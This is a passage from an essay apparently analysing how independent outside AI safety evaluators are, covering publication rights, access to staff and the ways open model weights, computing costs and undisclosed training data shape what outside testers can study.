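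Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A list of grants wouldn't show this tie. Refusing the money is a sign of independence, but Goodfire's owners may still hope for another offer. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

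A right to publish also does little good if evaluators aren't allowed to see the problems they would report. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

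The terms for outside testers are far better than they were. METR said of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude that it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and that the work should not be called an audit. But in 2025 OpenAI still required testers to get its approval before publishing the results of pre-release testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

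### What open weights change

Researchers can test an open-weight model after its release without such an agreement. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three, which METR labels "No company involvement", covered models by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, both known for open-weight models.

Open weights help governments too. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Z.ai could not have kept GLM-5.2 from British testers once its weights were public. Outsiders can also test a closed model through the developer's paid service, but the developer can close their account or change the model between tests. Downloaded weights stay the same,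 so a second team can test exactly what the first team tested.

Open weights weaken a company's hold over researchers. If Meta dislikes a study of Muse Spark Open, it can stop funding the team, but it can't take away the model. It also has less to gain from suppressing a bad result, because someone else could soon find the same thing.

Companies regain some of that power because computing is expensive. If every attempt cost $46, as in UK AISI's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, the 680 attempts needed to detect a five-point difference in success rates would cost about $31,000 per tool. The 19,500 needed for a one-point difference would cost about $900,000. Retraining a model to imitate a capable attacker would cost extra. A university team might have to ask a company for computing credits, perhaps the one whose model it wants to test. Credits from a government or a cloud provider with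 no stake in the result would avoid this.

Developers also seldom publish all their training data. Without it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data, which was a difficulty in tests of GLM-5.3. They also can't check a developer's claim that it removed dangerous biology papers before training. They can test the model with questions about the material, but if it fails to answer, the knowledge might be missing or they might have asked badly. Researchers who accept company help should therefore ask for a way to search the training data, which is harder to get elsewhere than the model.

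Open weights help economic research less than they help other kinds of research. An economist who downloads a model learns nothing about how much money its users saved. That information is in the accounts of thousands of businesses and the records of hosting companies, and the developer may not have it either.

Before release, the developer of an open-weight model has as much control over it as the developer of a closed one. Researchers may agree to confidentiality in return for early access, and a badly written contract could stop them from publishing even after everyone else is free to test the model. One sentence in the contract can prevent this: "From the day the weights become public, nothing in this agreement restricts the publication of results that the researchers can reproduce with the public weights."
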